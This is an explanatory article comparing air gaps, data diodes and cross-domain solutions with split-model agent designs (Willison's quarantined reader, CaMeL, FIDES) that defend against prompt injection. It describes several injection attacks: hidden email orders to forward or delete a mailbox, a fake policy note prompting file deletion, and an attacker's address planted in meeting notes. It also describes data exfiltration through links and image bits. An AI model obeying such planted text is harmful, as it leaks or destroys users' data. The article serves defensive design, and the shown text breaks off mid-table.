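# What breached air gaps teach about quarantining AI models that read untrusted content

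## Air gaps, prompt injection and the idea of a quarantined model

An air gap is the absence of any network connection, wired or wireless, between a protected computer system and the outside world. *Internet Security Glossary, Version 2* (Shirey, 2007) defines it as an arrangement in which two systems have no physical connection and any data transfer between them is done by hand, under human control. For example, a person might carry a disk from one computer to another across a room.

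An air gap removes automatic traffic, but staff still carry removable media (USB drives, discs and other portable storage) across it. They do this because the isolated computers need software updates and new documents, and somebody has to get results out of them.

Organisations accept this inconvenience for their most critical systems. The security company ESET (2021) gives as examples voting systems and the industrial controls that run pipelines, power grids and nuclear centrifuges. Such controls are operational technology, the computers and controllers that run physical equipment. According to the Center for Internet Security's *SATAn Targets Air-Gapped Computers with Data Theft, Spying*, air-gapped systems typically protect highly confidential information or control a critical process, and they usually belong to military organisations, industrial operators, and American state and local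 bodies.

In an ordinary intrusion, the attacker uses the network to get into a machine, to send commands to the malware running there, and later to retrieve stolen files. An air gap blocks all three uses. Someone can still carry malware in on a drive, but its makers can't then control it directly from a distance, and it has no network over which to send anything back. Theft deserves as much attention as sabotage. ESET compared the 17 malicious toolkits for attacking air-gapped networks that were publicly known by December 2021, and found that every one was designed at least partly for some form of espionage.

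### Prompt injection

AI agents have a different weakness, which has led some of their designers to a similar remedy. An agent is a language model, a program that produces text by repeatedly predicting what comes next, with access to tools such as email, a calendar or a payment system. The model itself only writes text. As the programmer Simon Willison (2023) explains in *The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants*, developers give the model a set format for requesting a tool. Ordinary code scans the model's output for that format, runs the tool, and puts the result into the model's next input. That result may be untrusted content, meaning text or files that an outsider could have written or altered, such as a web page or an email.

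Prompt injection occurs when a language model follows instructions hidden in content it reads. Suppose a user asks an AI assistant to summarise the morning's email, and a message from a stranger tells the assistant to forward the whole mailbox to an outside address. A vulnerable assistant forwards the mailbox instead of just summarising the message.

An attacker can inject a prompt without logging in to anything, by writing something that the system will later read. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post by David C for Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, gives the example of a recruiter whose software uses a model to score CVs. One candidate hides an instruction in their CV to approve the application.

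The weakness arises because the developer's instructions, the user's request and the stranger's email all reach the model as one stream of text. Developers put markers between the parts, but the markers are also just text. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) explain in *The Landscape of Prompt Injection Threats in LLM Agents* that the model processes everything as a single sequence, and that untrusted passages can imitate trusted ones.

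Older software had versions of the same fault. In SQL injection, an attacker types a database command into a web form that expects, say, a surname, and the database runs it. Programmers fixed this with parameterised queries, which set the structure of the command before the user's input arrives, so the input cannot become part of the command. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (Narisetty, Kore and colleagues, 2026) groups prompt injection with SQL injection and two other classic flaws, buffer overflows and cross-site scripting. In all four, the system treats data as commands. Engineers brought the older three under control by changing the structure of the software, and had much less success trying to recognise hostile input. Prompt injection is the only one of the four for which Narisetty and colleagues list no fix, because natural language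 has no grammar that marks which sentences are orders and which are quotations.

David C thinks the comparison with SQL injection does harm because it encourages developers to expect the same kind of fix. A database engine handles instructions and data differently, but a language model only predicts the next token (a word or a piece of one), so prompt injection may never have a complete fix. Despite their disagreement, both sources conclude that developers cannot rely on the model to keep instructions and data apart, and that ordinary software around the model has to limit what it can do. David C points out that a filter that blocks suspicious phrases will not work, because an attacker can rephrase an instruction in endless ways.

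### The quarantined reader and the privileged planner

Willison, who had named prompt injection the year before, proposed one such arrangement in April 2023. It uses two language models and a controller, which is ordinary software. The first model, the quarantined reader, reads untrusted content and has no tools; Willison expects it to go rogue at any moment. The second, the privileged planner, takes the user's request, plans the work and directs the tools, but never receives untrusted content. The controller runs the plan and moves values between the models and the tools. When the reader produces a summary, the controller stores it and gives the planner only a placeholder name, which the planner can use in its plan without seeing the summary.

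In the mailbox example, the reader may well try to follow the stranger's order, but it can't forward anything, and the planner, which can, never receives the order.

Willison called the idea "pretty bad" in the same post. It makes assistants harder to build and less pleasant to use, and a single programming mistake that lets untrusted text reach the planner removes the protection. Researchers have nonetheless built on it, and most later designs that separate reading from acting descend from it or closely resemble it.

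### Keeping harm out and keeping secrets in

Isolation can protect integrity, which means keeping harmful input from changing what a system does, and confidentiality, which means keeping secrets from people who have no right to them. *Language-Based Agent Control* (2026), a paper on programming agents safely, reduces these aims to asking what sources influenced any piece of data and who may observe it.

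Researchers working on military computers wrote down rules for both secrecy and trust in the 1970s. Bell and LaPadula (1973), in *Secure Computer Systems*, treated a security compromise as unauthorised access to information. Under the Bell-LaPadula rule for secrecy, a program may not read anything more secret than its clearance allows, or write anything to a less secret place. Kenneth Biba set out a matching rule for trust in *Integrity Considerations for Secure Computer Systems* (1977), a MITRE report for the US Air Force. Under the strict form of the Biba rule, a program may not take in anything less trustworthy than itself, or alter anything more trustworthy.

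Under the secrecy rule, a program *s* may read a file *o* only if level(*o*) ≤ level(*s*), and may alter it only if level(*s*) ≤ level(*o*). The integrity rule reverses both inequalities. Secrets may therefore move only towards higher clearance, and influence only from the more trusted to the less. A ministry that cares only about its secrets could let data in and stop it leaving, while a power station that cares only about its controls could block incoming data instead. An air gap blocks automatic traffic in both directions, so it suits both.

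Biba also distinguished direct sabotage from indirect sabotage, comparing the first to attacking someone with a knife and the second to poisoning their food. Prompt injection is indirect, because the attacker supplies content for the agent to read rather than breaking into the agent itself. According to MITRE's report, stopping indirect sabotage requires knowing, at every access, where a piece of information first came from and what path it took. Some agent designs now record this in a provenance label, a tag with a value's origin and permitted uses.

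Two of the 1977 report's methods for keeping untrusted data from corrupting trusted programs closely resemble agent designs. In the "low-water mark" version, a program may read anything, but its own trust level drops to that of the least trustworthy thing it has read. David C reports an equivalent rule for language models, from an exchange between Willison and Baibhav Bista, that a model processing somebody's text should keep only the privileges one would give that person. An assistant under this rule loses its access to the mailbox as soon as it opens a stranger's email. The strict version forbids a program from reading anything less trustworthy than itself, and the planner in Willison's design works under this restriction. Biba noted that a program under the low-water mark can lose the access it needs to do its work and recover only by restarting, and that the strict rule prevents a program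 from reading many files.

Willison's split protects integrity much better than confidentiality. Narisetty and colleagues say it separates programs by integrity, and rate its protection of secrets as only partial. The quarantined model may handle private data along with hostile text. It cannot send an email, but it can write a link or an image reference into a summary, with the private data in the web address. The data leaves when the user clicks the link or the interface loads the image. Willison recognized this and set separate restrictions on links and images.

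Attackers often break both integrity and confidentiality in the same attack. In the forwarded mailbox example, integrity fails when a stranger's sentence decides what the assistant does, and confidentiality fails when the assistant forwards the mail. Wang and colleagues collected 37 papers on prompt injection attacks, of which 30 covered attacks on integrity and four covered attacks on confidentiality. They note that data-theft attacks increasingly work by hijacking the agent first. Because these figures count research papers, they are weak evidence of how often real attackers target either property.

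### The parts side by side

An air-gapped site and a split agent both separate the privileged part of the system from the part exposed to untrusted input. Their components match up roughly as follows.

| Air-gapped site | Split agent | What they share |
|---|---|---|
| Protected network | Privileged planner, with the tools it directs | The power to do damage |
| Outside network | Quarantined reader, with the content it reads | Possible control by an attacker |
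| USB drive | Data passed on from the reader | Outside material that crosses the boundary |
| Contractor | User | A trusted person who may bring in hostile material unknowingly |

The last row fits best. A contractor who plugs in an infected drive is a courier, someone who carries data across a boundary, knowingly or not. Willison's design treats everything the user types as fully trusted, and he concedes that it fails if someone tricks the user into pasting in untrusted text.

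The row for the USB drive needs a qualification. A drive can carry a program that the protected computer then runs, whereas the planner never reads the data that the controller passes along, although the tools do use it. Girrens and Wang (2026), in *SPA*, give the example of an invoice that contains an attacker's bank account number. The user asks the agent to pay the invoice, the planner draws up the correct steps, and the money goes to the attacker without any hidden instruction. By Biba's standard this is still a failure, because untrustworthy data has determined a trusted action.

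The boundaries also differ. By Shirey's definition a split agent has no air gap, because its controller moves data across automatically, perhaps many times in one task. Its boundary is more like two devices that organisations install where a complete gap would be unworkable: the data diode, whose hardware lets data pass in one direction only, and the cross-domain solution, which inspects, rebuilds or blocks what passes between networks of different trust. The planner is also less isolated than a protected network, because many of the tools it directs, including email, are designed to reach the outside world. The agent's separation also depends on the controller's code being correct, rather than on the absence of a cable, as in an air gap.

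Attackers have got into air-gapped systems, and data has got out, through removable media, through people the owners trusted, and over connections that nobody had recorded or that somebody had allowed for convenience. The public record of these breaches can help show which failures recur when the protected system is a planner and the outside is a quarantined reader. For each failure, the answer depends on what crossed the boundary, what acted on it on the far side, and whether the agent has a counterpart to both.

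## The case for enforced separation: data diodes and cross-domain solutions

Many engineers who build isolated networks blame the breaches on exceptions to the isolation. They think a boundary holds if hardware, or software simple enough to check thoroughly, enforces it, and that attackers get in where staff have bypassed it. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Fundamentals of Cross Domain Solutions* (2019), an introduction to connecting networks with different levels of trust, comes close to this position. The agency says that staff effectively bridge an air gap as soon as they pass removable media between two systems, and that attackers have broken into isolated networks this way.

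Manufacturers make stronger claims. In *Air-Gapped Networks and Data Diodes*, Owl Cyber Defense promises that a facility can send data out through one of the company's devices while "absolutely guaranteeing" that no hacker or malware gets in through it. The guarantee covers the device, but not malware that a contractor brings in on a USB drive.

A firewall filters traffic between two networks by following rules that staff write in software. Staff can get a rule wrong, and an attacker who takes over the firewall can rewrite them all. A data diode avoids both problems because its hardware can physically carry data only one way. This argument establishes what cannot pass through a particular device, but not how often organisations build another way in.

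### How a data diode works

Ordinary network connections carry data in both directions, even when only one side has anything to send. The receiving computer returns short acknowledgements, and the sender resends anything the receiver has not acknowledged. So a connection that a power station uses only to send out its logs is also a way in.

A data diode removes the path from the receiving side back into the sending side. In the usual design, the sending half has a light source and no light detector, the receiving half has a detector and no light source, and an optical fibre joins them. According to Owl, only light crosses between the two halves, with no electrical connection. Even an attacker who replaces all the software on the receiving computer cannot signal back through the diode, because the receiving half has no light source.

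Most programs can't work over such a link directly, so engineers place a computer called a proxy on each side to stand in for the distant end. Suppose a pumping station sends a log file to head office every hour.

1. The station's computer opens an ordinary connection to the proxy on its own side and sends the file. The proxy returns the acknowledgements that head office would normally have sent.
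2. The proxy closes that connection, cuts the file into numbered packets and hands them to the transmitter.
3. The transmitter sends the packets as pulses of light. Nothing comes back, so the proxy never learns whether they arrived.
4. The proxy on the far side puts the packets in order, checks for missing or damaged ones, and opens a new connection to deliver the file.

Ending one connection and starting another in this way is called a protocol break. The Australian Signals Directorate gives the example of ending a connection that uses TCP, the internet's standard protocol for acknowledged delivery, and resending the data with UDP, which needs no reply. The break also stops some attacks carried in the control information that manages a connection rather than in the file, because that information goes no further than the first proxy. With UDP, however, a lost packet stays lost unless the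 engineers have planned for it, for instance by sending everything twice.

Software can produce one-way traffic too. *Secure connectivity principles for Operational Technology (OT)*, which Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) published in 2026 with agencies from six other countries, accepts UDP and a set of network rules as the simplest version, and suggests hardware for sites at higher risk. The NCSC explains that the advantage of a diode is that a wrong setting cannot restore two-way communication.

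Owl argues that a network with a diode still has an air gap because the device contains a gap. Under Shirey's definition the network has no air gap, since data crosses without anyone carrying it. The Australian Signals Directorate classes a diode as a permanent connection. It warns that such a connection into an isolated network is likely to undermine the benefits of the air gap unless the organisation thoroughly controls what passes through it.

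### Which way the diode points

Organisations install the same device in opposite directions for opposite reasons.

| | Diode pointing out of a plant | Diode pointing into a secret network |
|---|---|---|
| What crosses | Temperatures, pressures, logs | Documents, software updates, logs |
| What cannot cross | Commands and malware from outside | Secrets, and malware's messages to its makers |
| What remains exposed | The secrecy of the readings | The integrity of the network |

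A power company that wants its turbine temperatures at head office would point the diode outwards. The NCSC recommends copying the plant's historian, the database that stores its readings, one way to a second historian in a buffer zone between the plant and the business network. Office staff then query the copy. An intruder in the office network might read or falsify the copy, but has no route through the diode to the turbine. An operator who suspects an intrusion can cut every other link and still monitor the plant from outside through the diode, while nobody outside can send anything into it.

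The main worry for a secret network is theft, so the diode lets data in but not out. Owl describes a major American bank that sends transaction records through diodes into a protected data vault. The NCSC suggests the same direction for feeding logs and recordings of network traffic into an isolated security monitoring system. Such recordings are hard to inspect and may well contain live attacks, since attacks are what the analysts are looking for.

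Each diode enforces only one of the two rules from the 1970s. The outward diode enforces Biba's rule for the plant, because nothing less trusted can influence the plant. The inward diode enforces the Bell-LaPadula rule, because nothing secret can flow to a less secret place.

An inward diode passes a malicious file as readily as a clean one, because it controls only the direction in which data travels. Once inside, the malware can delete or corrupt whatever it reaches, but it cannot send data back through the diode. This defeats one kind of attack on the Australian agency's list of threats, in which an outsider sends in malicious software to leak secrets along the return path (any route by which information flows back against the intended direction). But the protection lasts only while no other route leads out, and most organisations that bring documents into a secret network also need to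 send some out.

The plant has a similar difficulty, because its outward diode also blocks software updates, which then have to arrive some other way. *Maintaining an Air Gap with a Data Diode*, Vereczki's article for the manufacturer OPSWAT, recommends a separate inbound process that uses removable media, malware scanning and staff approval. The diode does not protect this inbound route, so its safety depends on the people who check the drives.

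### What a cross-domain solution adds

A cross-domain solution addresses this weakness by controlling which data passes as well as its direction. It blocks everything except data that matches a policy its owners wrote in advance. The Australian Signals Directorate describes it as a combination of filters, proxies, logs and staff procedures that may also include a diode.

Antivirus software checks incoming files by comparing them with known malware. *Secure UK government networks & systems*, a supplier's brochure, points out that such software misses attacks nobody has seen before and needs regular updates, for which someone must open a channel into the isolated network. The Australian agency still includes scanning, but prefers to neutralise malicious content without needing to recognise it. Converting every file to a different format usually stops code hidden in the original from working,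 even if nobody knew it was there.

Complicated file formats are the underlying problem. A PDF can hold fonts, images, links, forms and small programs, sometimes nested inside one another, and a program called a parser has to take all this apart before a computer can display the page. Attackers build malformed files that trigger bugs in the parser and give them control of it. In *Best Practices for Secure Data Intake*, written for the American defence research agency DARPA, Bratus recommends simple data formats and strict validation before any application processes the input. Bratus also recommends generating the validation code automatically from a precise description of the format, which leaves programmers fewer chances to make mistakes.

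A filter that inspects PDFs also has to parse them, so the same attack can compromise it. Everfox, which sells such filters, acknowledges that an attacker might exploit a flaw in the checker and then gain unconstrained access to parts of the network. It therefore matters which side of the boundary the checker is on. Some organisations bring untrusted files in through a diode and clean them with software on the protected side, but the NCSC does not accept this as a cross-domain design. At a minimum, it wants hardware to verify the structure of untrusted content, because software parsers may have flaws.

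Hardware can't practically verify a whole PDF, though. In an approach called "transform and verify", software first converts the complicated file into a much simpler format, and a separate verifier then checks that the result is in that format. Glasswall's *Boost your Hardsec deployments with turbocharged, zero-trust CDR file protection* credits the approach to the NCSC's standard pattern for importing information from an untrusted source without importing malware. Glasswall's verifier is a field-programmable gate array, a chip whose circuits engineers configure for a particular job.

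The converter has to parse the hostile file, so a sensible designer assumes that some file will eventually compromise it. An attacker who controls the converter can send the verifier anything, but the verifier passes only data in the simple format. Security therefore depends on the verifier, which can be small enough to check exhaustively because the format is so simple.

An uncompressed image, for example, is easy to verify. If it is 800 pixels wide and 600 high, with three bytes of colour for each pixel, it contains exactly 800 × 600 × 3 = 1,440,000 bytes of colour data. The verifier needs to check only that the dimensions are within limits and that the length is right, because any combination of that many bytes is a valid picture. Compressed formats such as JPEG are far harder to verify, because the program that opens the file has to follow a chain of instructions to reconstruct the picture.

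Content disarm and reconstruction, a related technique, is easier on users. The software takes a file apart, removes every element that does not conform to the format's official specification, and builds a clean copy. It does the same to any embedded files. A Word document can come out as a Word document with its layout mostly intact. But the new document is still in a complicated format, so the protected side's safety depends on the software that rebuilt it. Everfox reduces this dependence by dividing the work between two machines. One extracts a description of the content from the risky file, and the other builds a new PDF from that description. Suppliers also combine the techniques. Glasswall, for example, adds a hardware check to its reconstruction software.

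### One report on its way into a secret network

Suppose a contractor emails a defence ministry a Word document reporting on a faulty radar. The document contains a photograph, an embedded spreadsheet and, unknown to the contractor, a malicious macro, which is a small program stored inside the document. An analyst who works on the ministry's secret network needs to read the report.

The report begins on the ministry's internet-connected network. The cross-domain solution confirms that this analyst may import files, records where the report came from, and checks that the policy allows Word documents. A scanner then looks for known malware, but this macro is new, so the scanner finds nothing. If it had recognised the macro, the system would have held the file until someone reviewed it, as the Australian Signals Directorate's security manual (2026) requires for files that staff import by hand.

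Next, software extracts the photograph and the spreadsheet from the document and discards the macro, because the ministry's policy permits no active content. It converts the text into plain characters, the spreadsheet into rows of values and the photograph into an uncompressed image, which removes formulas, comments and most of the layout. The Australian agency calls such a conversion "lossy", meaning that it loses part of the original but keeps the information people need for their work.

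A proxy ends the network connection and passes the simplified pieces through a diode. On the protected side, a hardware verifier checks that the text contains only permitted characters and is not too long, that each spreadsheet row has the expected number of columns, and that the image has the right number of bytes for its dimensions. It blocks any piece that fails. If the verifier breaks down, the channel should close, since the agency wants every failure to leave the system in a safe state.

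Software inside the secret network then assembles a new document from the verified pieces. The analyst opens this document, which contains the contractor's words and picture but was made by the ministry's own software.

If the macro had been a more sophisticated attack that took over the conversion software as it parsed the document, the attacker could have changed the text or substituted another photograph. They still couldn't have sent a program across, because the simple formats have no place for one.

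The conversion deliberately preserves the meaning of the contractor's sentences, whether or not they are true. If the report gives a wrong measurement or advises the ministry to switch the radar off, the analyst will read exactly that. The Australian agency does ask for policies that cover the meaning of data as well as its format, and the NCSC recommends checking that values fall within an expected range. Such a check would reject a turbine temperature of 9,000 degrees but accept a false one within the expected range.

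### Getting the reply out

The analyst now writes back to the contractor, drawing on secret records of how the radar performs. The reply has to leave by a different path. The Australian Signals Directorate wants the inward and outward flows physically separate, each with its own filters, because the inward filters screen for malicious content and the outward filters screen for secrets.

Some outgoing checks are mechanical. A fixed-format message can carry a classification field, and the system refuses to release a message marked above the destination network's level. But a person has to read a letter in ordinary prose. The Australian security manual advises that a trustworthy person, such as the chief information security officer or a delegate, review and authorise whatever leaves a secret or top secret system. New Zealand's signals intelligence agency, the GCSB (2025), similarly restricts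 the job to a strictly limited list of approved people, with security clearances where necessary.

Reviewers have to know the subject well enough to recognise a secret. They also need software that reveals hidden content, such as deleted passages or editing history. The Australian agency warns that people are unreliable at finding hidden content without such help, and that they get worse as messages become longer or more frequent. So human review may work for a few letters a day, but is a poor way to control a continuous stream of data.

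Deliberately hidden data is harder still. Suppose that malware already inside the secret network changes only the last bit of each colour byte in the 800 by 600 photograph. No viewer would notice the difference, but the picture would carry 1,440,000 hidden bits, or 180,000 bytes, enough for about a hundred pages of plain text. It would also pass the verifier, since it has the correct length and every byte is still a legitimate colour. A filter could destroy the message by scrambling those last bits on the way out, but the attacker could then hide it somewhere else. The Australian agency concedes that there are effectively unlimited ways to hide data within valid data, and that a cross-domain solution that handles complex files can therefore reduce the capacity of hidden channels but is unlikely to eliminate them.

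Hidden data matters less on the way in, because it does nothing unless a program on the protected side is already set up to find it. Enforced separation is therefore better at blocking hostile code than at preventing leaks, at least once an organisation has allowed anything to leave.

The Australian Signals Directorate describes a pair of diodes, one in each direction, with filtering servers around them, as a common way to build a two-way cross-domain solution. The NCSC's 2026 principles, to which the Australians contributed, warn against using a diode in each direction when a program on the protected side both processes the untrusted content and manages the traffic in the two directions. An attacker who takes over that program with a malicious file can receive commands through the inward diode and send secrets through the outward one. The pair then amounts to an ordinary two-way connection,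 even though each diode works as designed.

### What the agencies expect of it

The Australian agency says that running a cross-domain solution securely is likely to cost significantly more than running other systems of similar size, and that its owners must reassess the risks whenever they want to use it for something new. It advises organisations to consider first whether they can do without one, perhaps by reusing an existing system or changing how they work so that less data has to cross. But anyone who connects secret or top secret networks without an assured cross-domain solution is going against the agency's guidance, at their own risk.

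The agencies also claim less than the manufacturers do. *Cross domain approach and architecture* (May 2026), from Britain's NCSC, treats cross-domain design as a way to analyse each data flow and choose controls for it. It rejects the idea that a single appliance between two networks can eliminate the risk. The guidance assumes that attackers can find or buy zero-days, flaws unknown to the system's maker, and combine several in one attack. Digital Watch's *NCSC publishes new cross-domain architecture guidance* reports that the NCSC is phasing out its original import and export patterns and will replace them over time with new cross-domain ones.

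The agencies make a more defensible case for enforced separation. A diode or a verifier strongly protects the one flow its designers analysed, but it gives no protection to flows they did not know about and little when the danger lies in what the words mean.

### AI in operational technology

Industrial operators have begun to consider where language models belong relative to such boundaries. The joint guidance *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology*, which the American Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), its Australian counterpart and seven other agencies published in December 2025, places AI systems on the Purdue model. This standard model describes an industrial site in levels, from the sensors and motors at level 0 to the company's business networks at levels 4 and 5.

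According to CISA and its partners, operators typically use predictive models at levels 0 to 3, for example to spot early signs that a machine is failing. They typically use large language models at levels 4 and 5, potentially on data exported from the plant. This data flows from the plant to the model, as it would through an outward diode. The agencies describe this arrangement as common practice, not as a rule.

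The NCSC's principles are closer to a rule. Every connection with the plant should start from inside it, one-way outward flows are preferable where possible, and monitoring, analytics and business systems should be able to observe the plant but not command it. A language model that analyses exported readings fits among those systems.

CISA and its partners list prompt injection among the risks of AI in these settings and say it could compromise the plant's network and endanger physical safety. Suppose a model at head office reads a pump's vibration data and suppliers' emails, and one email contains a hidden instruction to report the pump as healthy. If the only link to the plant is an outward diode, the model cannot change the pump's speed, whatever the email tells it to do.

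The agencies note that when an operator gathers readings in one place, an attacker who obtains them can plan a more precise attack on the physical process. An outward diode does not reduce this risk, because it is designed to let the readings out.

A diode also doesn't control what people do with the model's output. The agencies expect some AI systems to make recommendations to plant operators, and they warn that operators who rely too heavily on AI may miss safety information that the system has missed. If an engineer believes the false report and cancels the pump's inspection, the attacker has influenced the plant without sending anything through the diode.

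## The case for enforced separation in AI agents

Some designers of AI agents reason much like the builders of data diodes. They assume an attacker will eventually fool any model that reads untrusted content, so they use ordinary software to limit what the fooled model can do. The published evidence that detection fails is much stronger than the evidence that separation works, partly because researchers have not yet attacked separated agents as hard as they have attacked detectors.

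### Detectors and attackers who adapt

Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, attacked twelve published defences and got past most of them more than 90% of the time. Ten are meant to stop prompt injection, and the other two are mainly meant to stop jailbreaks, in which users themselves try to make a model break its rules. Most of the original papers had reported that almost no attacks succeeded.

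Those papers had generally tried a fixed list of known attacks, or automated attacks not tailored to the defence. Nasr and colleagues tailored their attacks to each defence. In the automated attacks, a program writes a hostile text, tries it on the defended model, scores how close it came to working, and uses the score to write a better one.

One of the defences, prompt sandwiching, repeats the user's request after the untrusted text so that the model does not lose track of it. The researchers tested it on AgentDojo, a benchmark of simulated office, travel, banking and messaging tasks with attacks planted in the data. The benchmark's own attacks succeeded as little as 1% of the time, but the adaptive attacks succeeded more than 95% of the time. One successful attack presented the attacker's task as a check the agent had to complete before carrying out the user's request. Repeating the request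 does not help against this attack, because the agent treats the attacker's task as part of the request.

Training a model on examples of attacks worked no better. Attack success against Meta SecAlign, a model trained this way, rose from 2% to 96% on the same benchmark. Adaptive attacks also got past four filters, which are separate models that classify text as safe or unsafe. They got past three of the filters more than 90% of the time and the fourth 71% of the time. One successful attack was disguised as a note saying that, under company policy, staff log each calendar change by deleting a certain file. A filter given only the note can't detect that the company has no such policy.

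These attackers had advantages that many real ones lack: plenty of computing power and, in the search against filters, the filter's confidence score after each attempt. Nasr and colleagues still consider filters useful against unsophisticated attackers. But they also ran a competition with more than 500 people, who had only limited feedback. On selected scenarios, the participants collectively beat the defence every time, while the automated search succeeded 69% of the time.

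In *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, Willison (2025) argues that a filter that catches 99% of attacks fails as a security measure because attackers will look for the other 1%. They can also try again. Narisetty and colleagues cite figures showing that adaptive attacks on Claude Opus 4.5, an older Anthropic model, succeeded on coding tasks 4.7% of the time with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63.0% with a hundred.

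None of the twelve defences separated reading from acting, so their failure is not direct evidence for or against designs that do.

### Summarising an email the planner never sees

Researchers at Google, Microsoft, ETH Zurich and elsewhere have described six ways to build an agent, assuming that some attacks will get through. Willison (2025), in *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, reports their shared principle that untrusted content, once an agent has taken it in, must be unable to trigger any harmful action. The strictest design never shows the model what its tools return, so the agent can open a web page for the user but can't read it. Another design fixes the list of actions before the agent reads anything. If a user asks it to email today's schedule to their boss, a malicious calendar entry can corrupt the text of the email but not change its recipient.

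Willison's split design is also one of the six. He illustrates it with a user who asks for a summary of their latest email. That email could come from a stranger and contain a hidden instruction to delete the mailbox.

1. The controller passes the user's request to the planner, which asks for the latest email under the name VAR1.
2. The controller fetches the email and stores its text as VAR1, without showing the text to the planner.
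3. The planner asks for the reader to summarise VAR1.
4. The controller replaces the name with the text of the email and sends it to the reader.
5. The reader writes a summary, or whatever the stranger has told it to write. The controller stores this as VAR2 and tells the planner only that the summary is ready.
6. The planner asks the controller to show VAR2 to the user, and the controller fills in the text.

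| | Email | Summary | Tools |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planner | Sees only the name VAR1 | Sees only the name VAR2 | Chooses which to use |
| Controller | Stores and copies the text | Stores and copies the text | Runs them |
| Reader | Reads the text | Writes the text | Has none |

The stranger's order therefore reaches only the reader, which has no tools, and the controller, which copies the words without acting on their meaning. The design does nothing to prevent the user from getting a false summary.

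Willison warns against showing the planner the reader's summary of an email, because a hostile email can make the reader repeat the attack in its summary. He allows one exception. The reader may sort a text into one of a fixed set of categories, and the controller may pass the answer to the planner after checking that it exactly matches one of them.

The controller then works like the hardware verifier in a cross-domain solution, which accepts only formats too simple to carry an attack. With four categories, the attacker can send the planner at most log₂ 4 = 2 bits of information, which is enough to pass off a complaint as an invoice but too little to hold an instruction.

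The safety of the exception depends on how narrow the format is. The design-patterns paper suggests letting a coding agent see outside documentation only as a formal list of functions, with names of up to 30 characters. Willison doubts that even this is safe, because a 30-character function name could still read like an order to delete files.

### An attacker's address in the meeting notes

In 2025 Google DeepMind published CaMeL, a split agent that builds on Willison's, and gave an example of an attack that his design does not stop. In the example, a user asks the agent to send Bob the document he requested at their last meeting, and explains that Bob's address and the document's name are in the meeting notes. The planner correctly decides to find the notes, extract the name and address, fetch the document and send it. Only the reader may see the notes, so the reader extracts the name and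 address.

Suppose an attacker adds an instruction to the notes, and the reader follows it and returns the attacker's address instead of Bob's. The controller stores the address without showing it to the planner, and the email tool sends the document there. The agent carries out every step of the plan in the right order, and the attacker's text never reaches the planner. Willison acknowledged that he had not known of this flaw.

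*Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026), a paper on multi-agent systems, describes the split as separating an agent's control flow (which actions it takes and in what order) from its processing of untrusted data. Willison's design protects the control flow, but the attack on Bob's document changes only a value that passes through it.

### How CaMeL checks where a value came from

CaMeL's planner writes its plan as a program in a restricted form of Python. For Bob's document, a simplified version might look like this:

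```
notes    = find_notes(meeting="latest")
title    = ask_reader("Which document does Bob want?", notes, format=Text)
address  = ask_reader("Where can Bob be reached?", notes, format=EmailAddress)
document = fetch(title)
send(document, to=address)
```

The reader has to answer in the format the program specifies. This stops it from returning a paragraph of instructions in place of an address, but an attacker's address fits the format and passes.

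A special interpreter acts as the controller and runs the program. It labels every value with where it came from and who may read it, and anything computed from a value inherits its label. The address came from notes that other people can edit, so it carries the notes' label.

The interpreter checks a policy before each tool call. The policy might always let the agent fetch notes but let it send email only to trusted recipients. If the reader returns Bob's address and the user has already listed it as trusted, the email goes out. If the reader returns an unknown address, the interpreter stops and asks the user, who may approve the email without looking closely. Another rule could check whether the recipient is allowed to read the document.

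None of this requires anyone to recognise an attack, but the interpreter also has no way to identify a legitimate value. If Bob has just changed his address, it treats his new address exactly as it treats the attacker's.

The split also benefits privacy. Extracting an address is easier than writing a program, so the reader can be a small model running on the user's own computer. The company that hosts the planner then never receives the user's documents.

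Narisetty and colleagues summarise the CaMeL developers' results on AgentDojo. With OpenAI's o3 model, CaMeL completed 77% of tasks under attack, compared with 84% for an undefended agent, and none of the attacks it is designed to stop succeeded. It used about 2.8 times as many input tokens, and somebody has to write its policies and keep them up to date. Its developers say they have not fully solved prompt injection.

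The protection also depends on the plan. According to *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026), a split agent can run only the tool calls its planner chose before seeing any outside data, as long as the reader has no control over the plan. Some requests make this condition hard to meet. In *AI Agents, Conversations, and Information Flow* (2026), Garby, Gordon and Sands reran CaMeL on a banking task that asks the agent to read a file and follow its instructions exactly. The planner could not see the file, so it wrote a program with a branch for each tool and let the file's contents determine which branches ran. With the policy checks switched off, whoever had written the file controlled the tools, and the planted attack succeeded.

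### FIDES and the partly informed planner

CaMeL's planner must write its program without seeing what the tools will return. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) describes FIDES, a Microsoft system whose planner works one step at a time and sees whatever it safely can.

FIDES labels each piece of data as trusted or untrusted and lists who may read it. When the agent combines two pieces, the result is untrusted if either piece was, and only people allowed to read both may read it. If Ana, Ben and Carla may read one document, and Ben, Carla and Dev may read another, only Ben and Carla may read a summary of the two.

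The planner's conversation also has a label. When a tool returns something less trusted than the conversation, FIDES hides it behind a variable name, as Willison's controller does, but shows the planner everything else. The planner can open the variable, but the whole conversation then becomes untrusted, and the policy blocks any consequential action the planner requests afterwards. This is the low-water mark from Biba's 1977 report, except that the planner can usually avoid triggering it.

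FIDES also extends Willison's exception for fixed categories. Suppose a user asks the agent to check three emails for a meeting request and, if there is one, add it to the calendar. The planner cannot choose its next step until it receives the result of that check.

The planner therefore sends the reader a yes-or-no question, and FIDES restricts the answer to yes or no. Opening the answer exposes the planner to one bit of untrusted information, which the policy can allow. The planner then has the reader extract the date and the names into a new variable, and passes that variable to the calendar tool without opening it. An attacker can still invent a meeting, but cannot turn the request into a bank transfer.

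Costa and colleagues tested FIDES on AgentDojo with GPT-4o, a model from 2024. The planted attacks succeeded 152 times against an ordinary agent, 21 times against FIDES with its policy checks off, and never against FIDES with them on. An even stricter agent, with no reader and no way for the planner to open a hidden value, resisted every attack even without policy checks, but it completed only 38% to 57% of the tasks, depending on the environment.

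The ordinary agent completed substantially fewer tasks with the policy checks, and FIDES recovered part of the loss in three of the four environments. The figures below are the percentages of tasks completed when there was no attack.

| Environment | Ordinary agent, no checks | Ordinary agent with checks | FIDES with checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Office | 75.0 | 37.0 | 59.0 |
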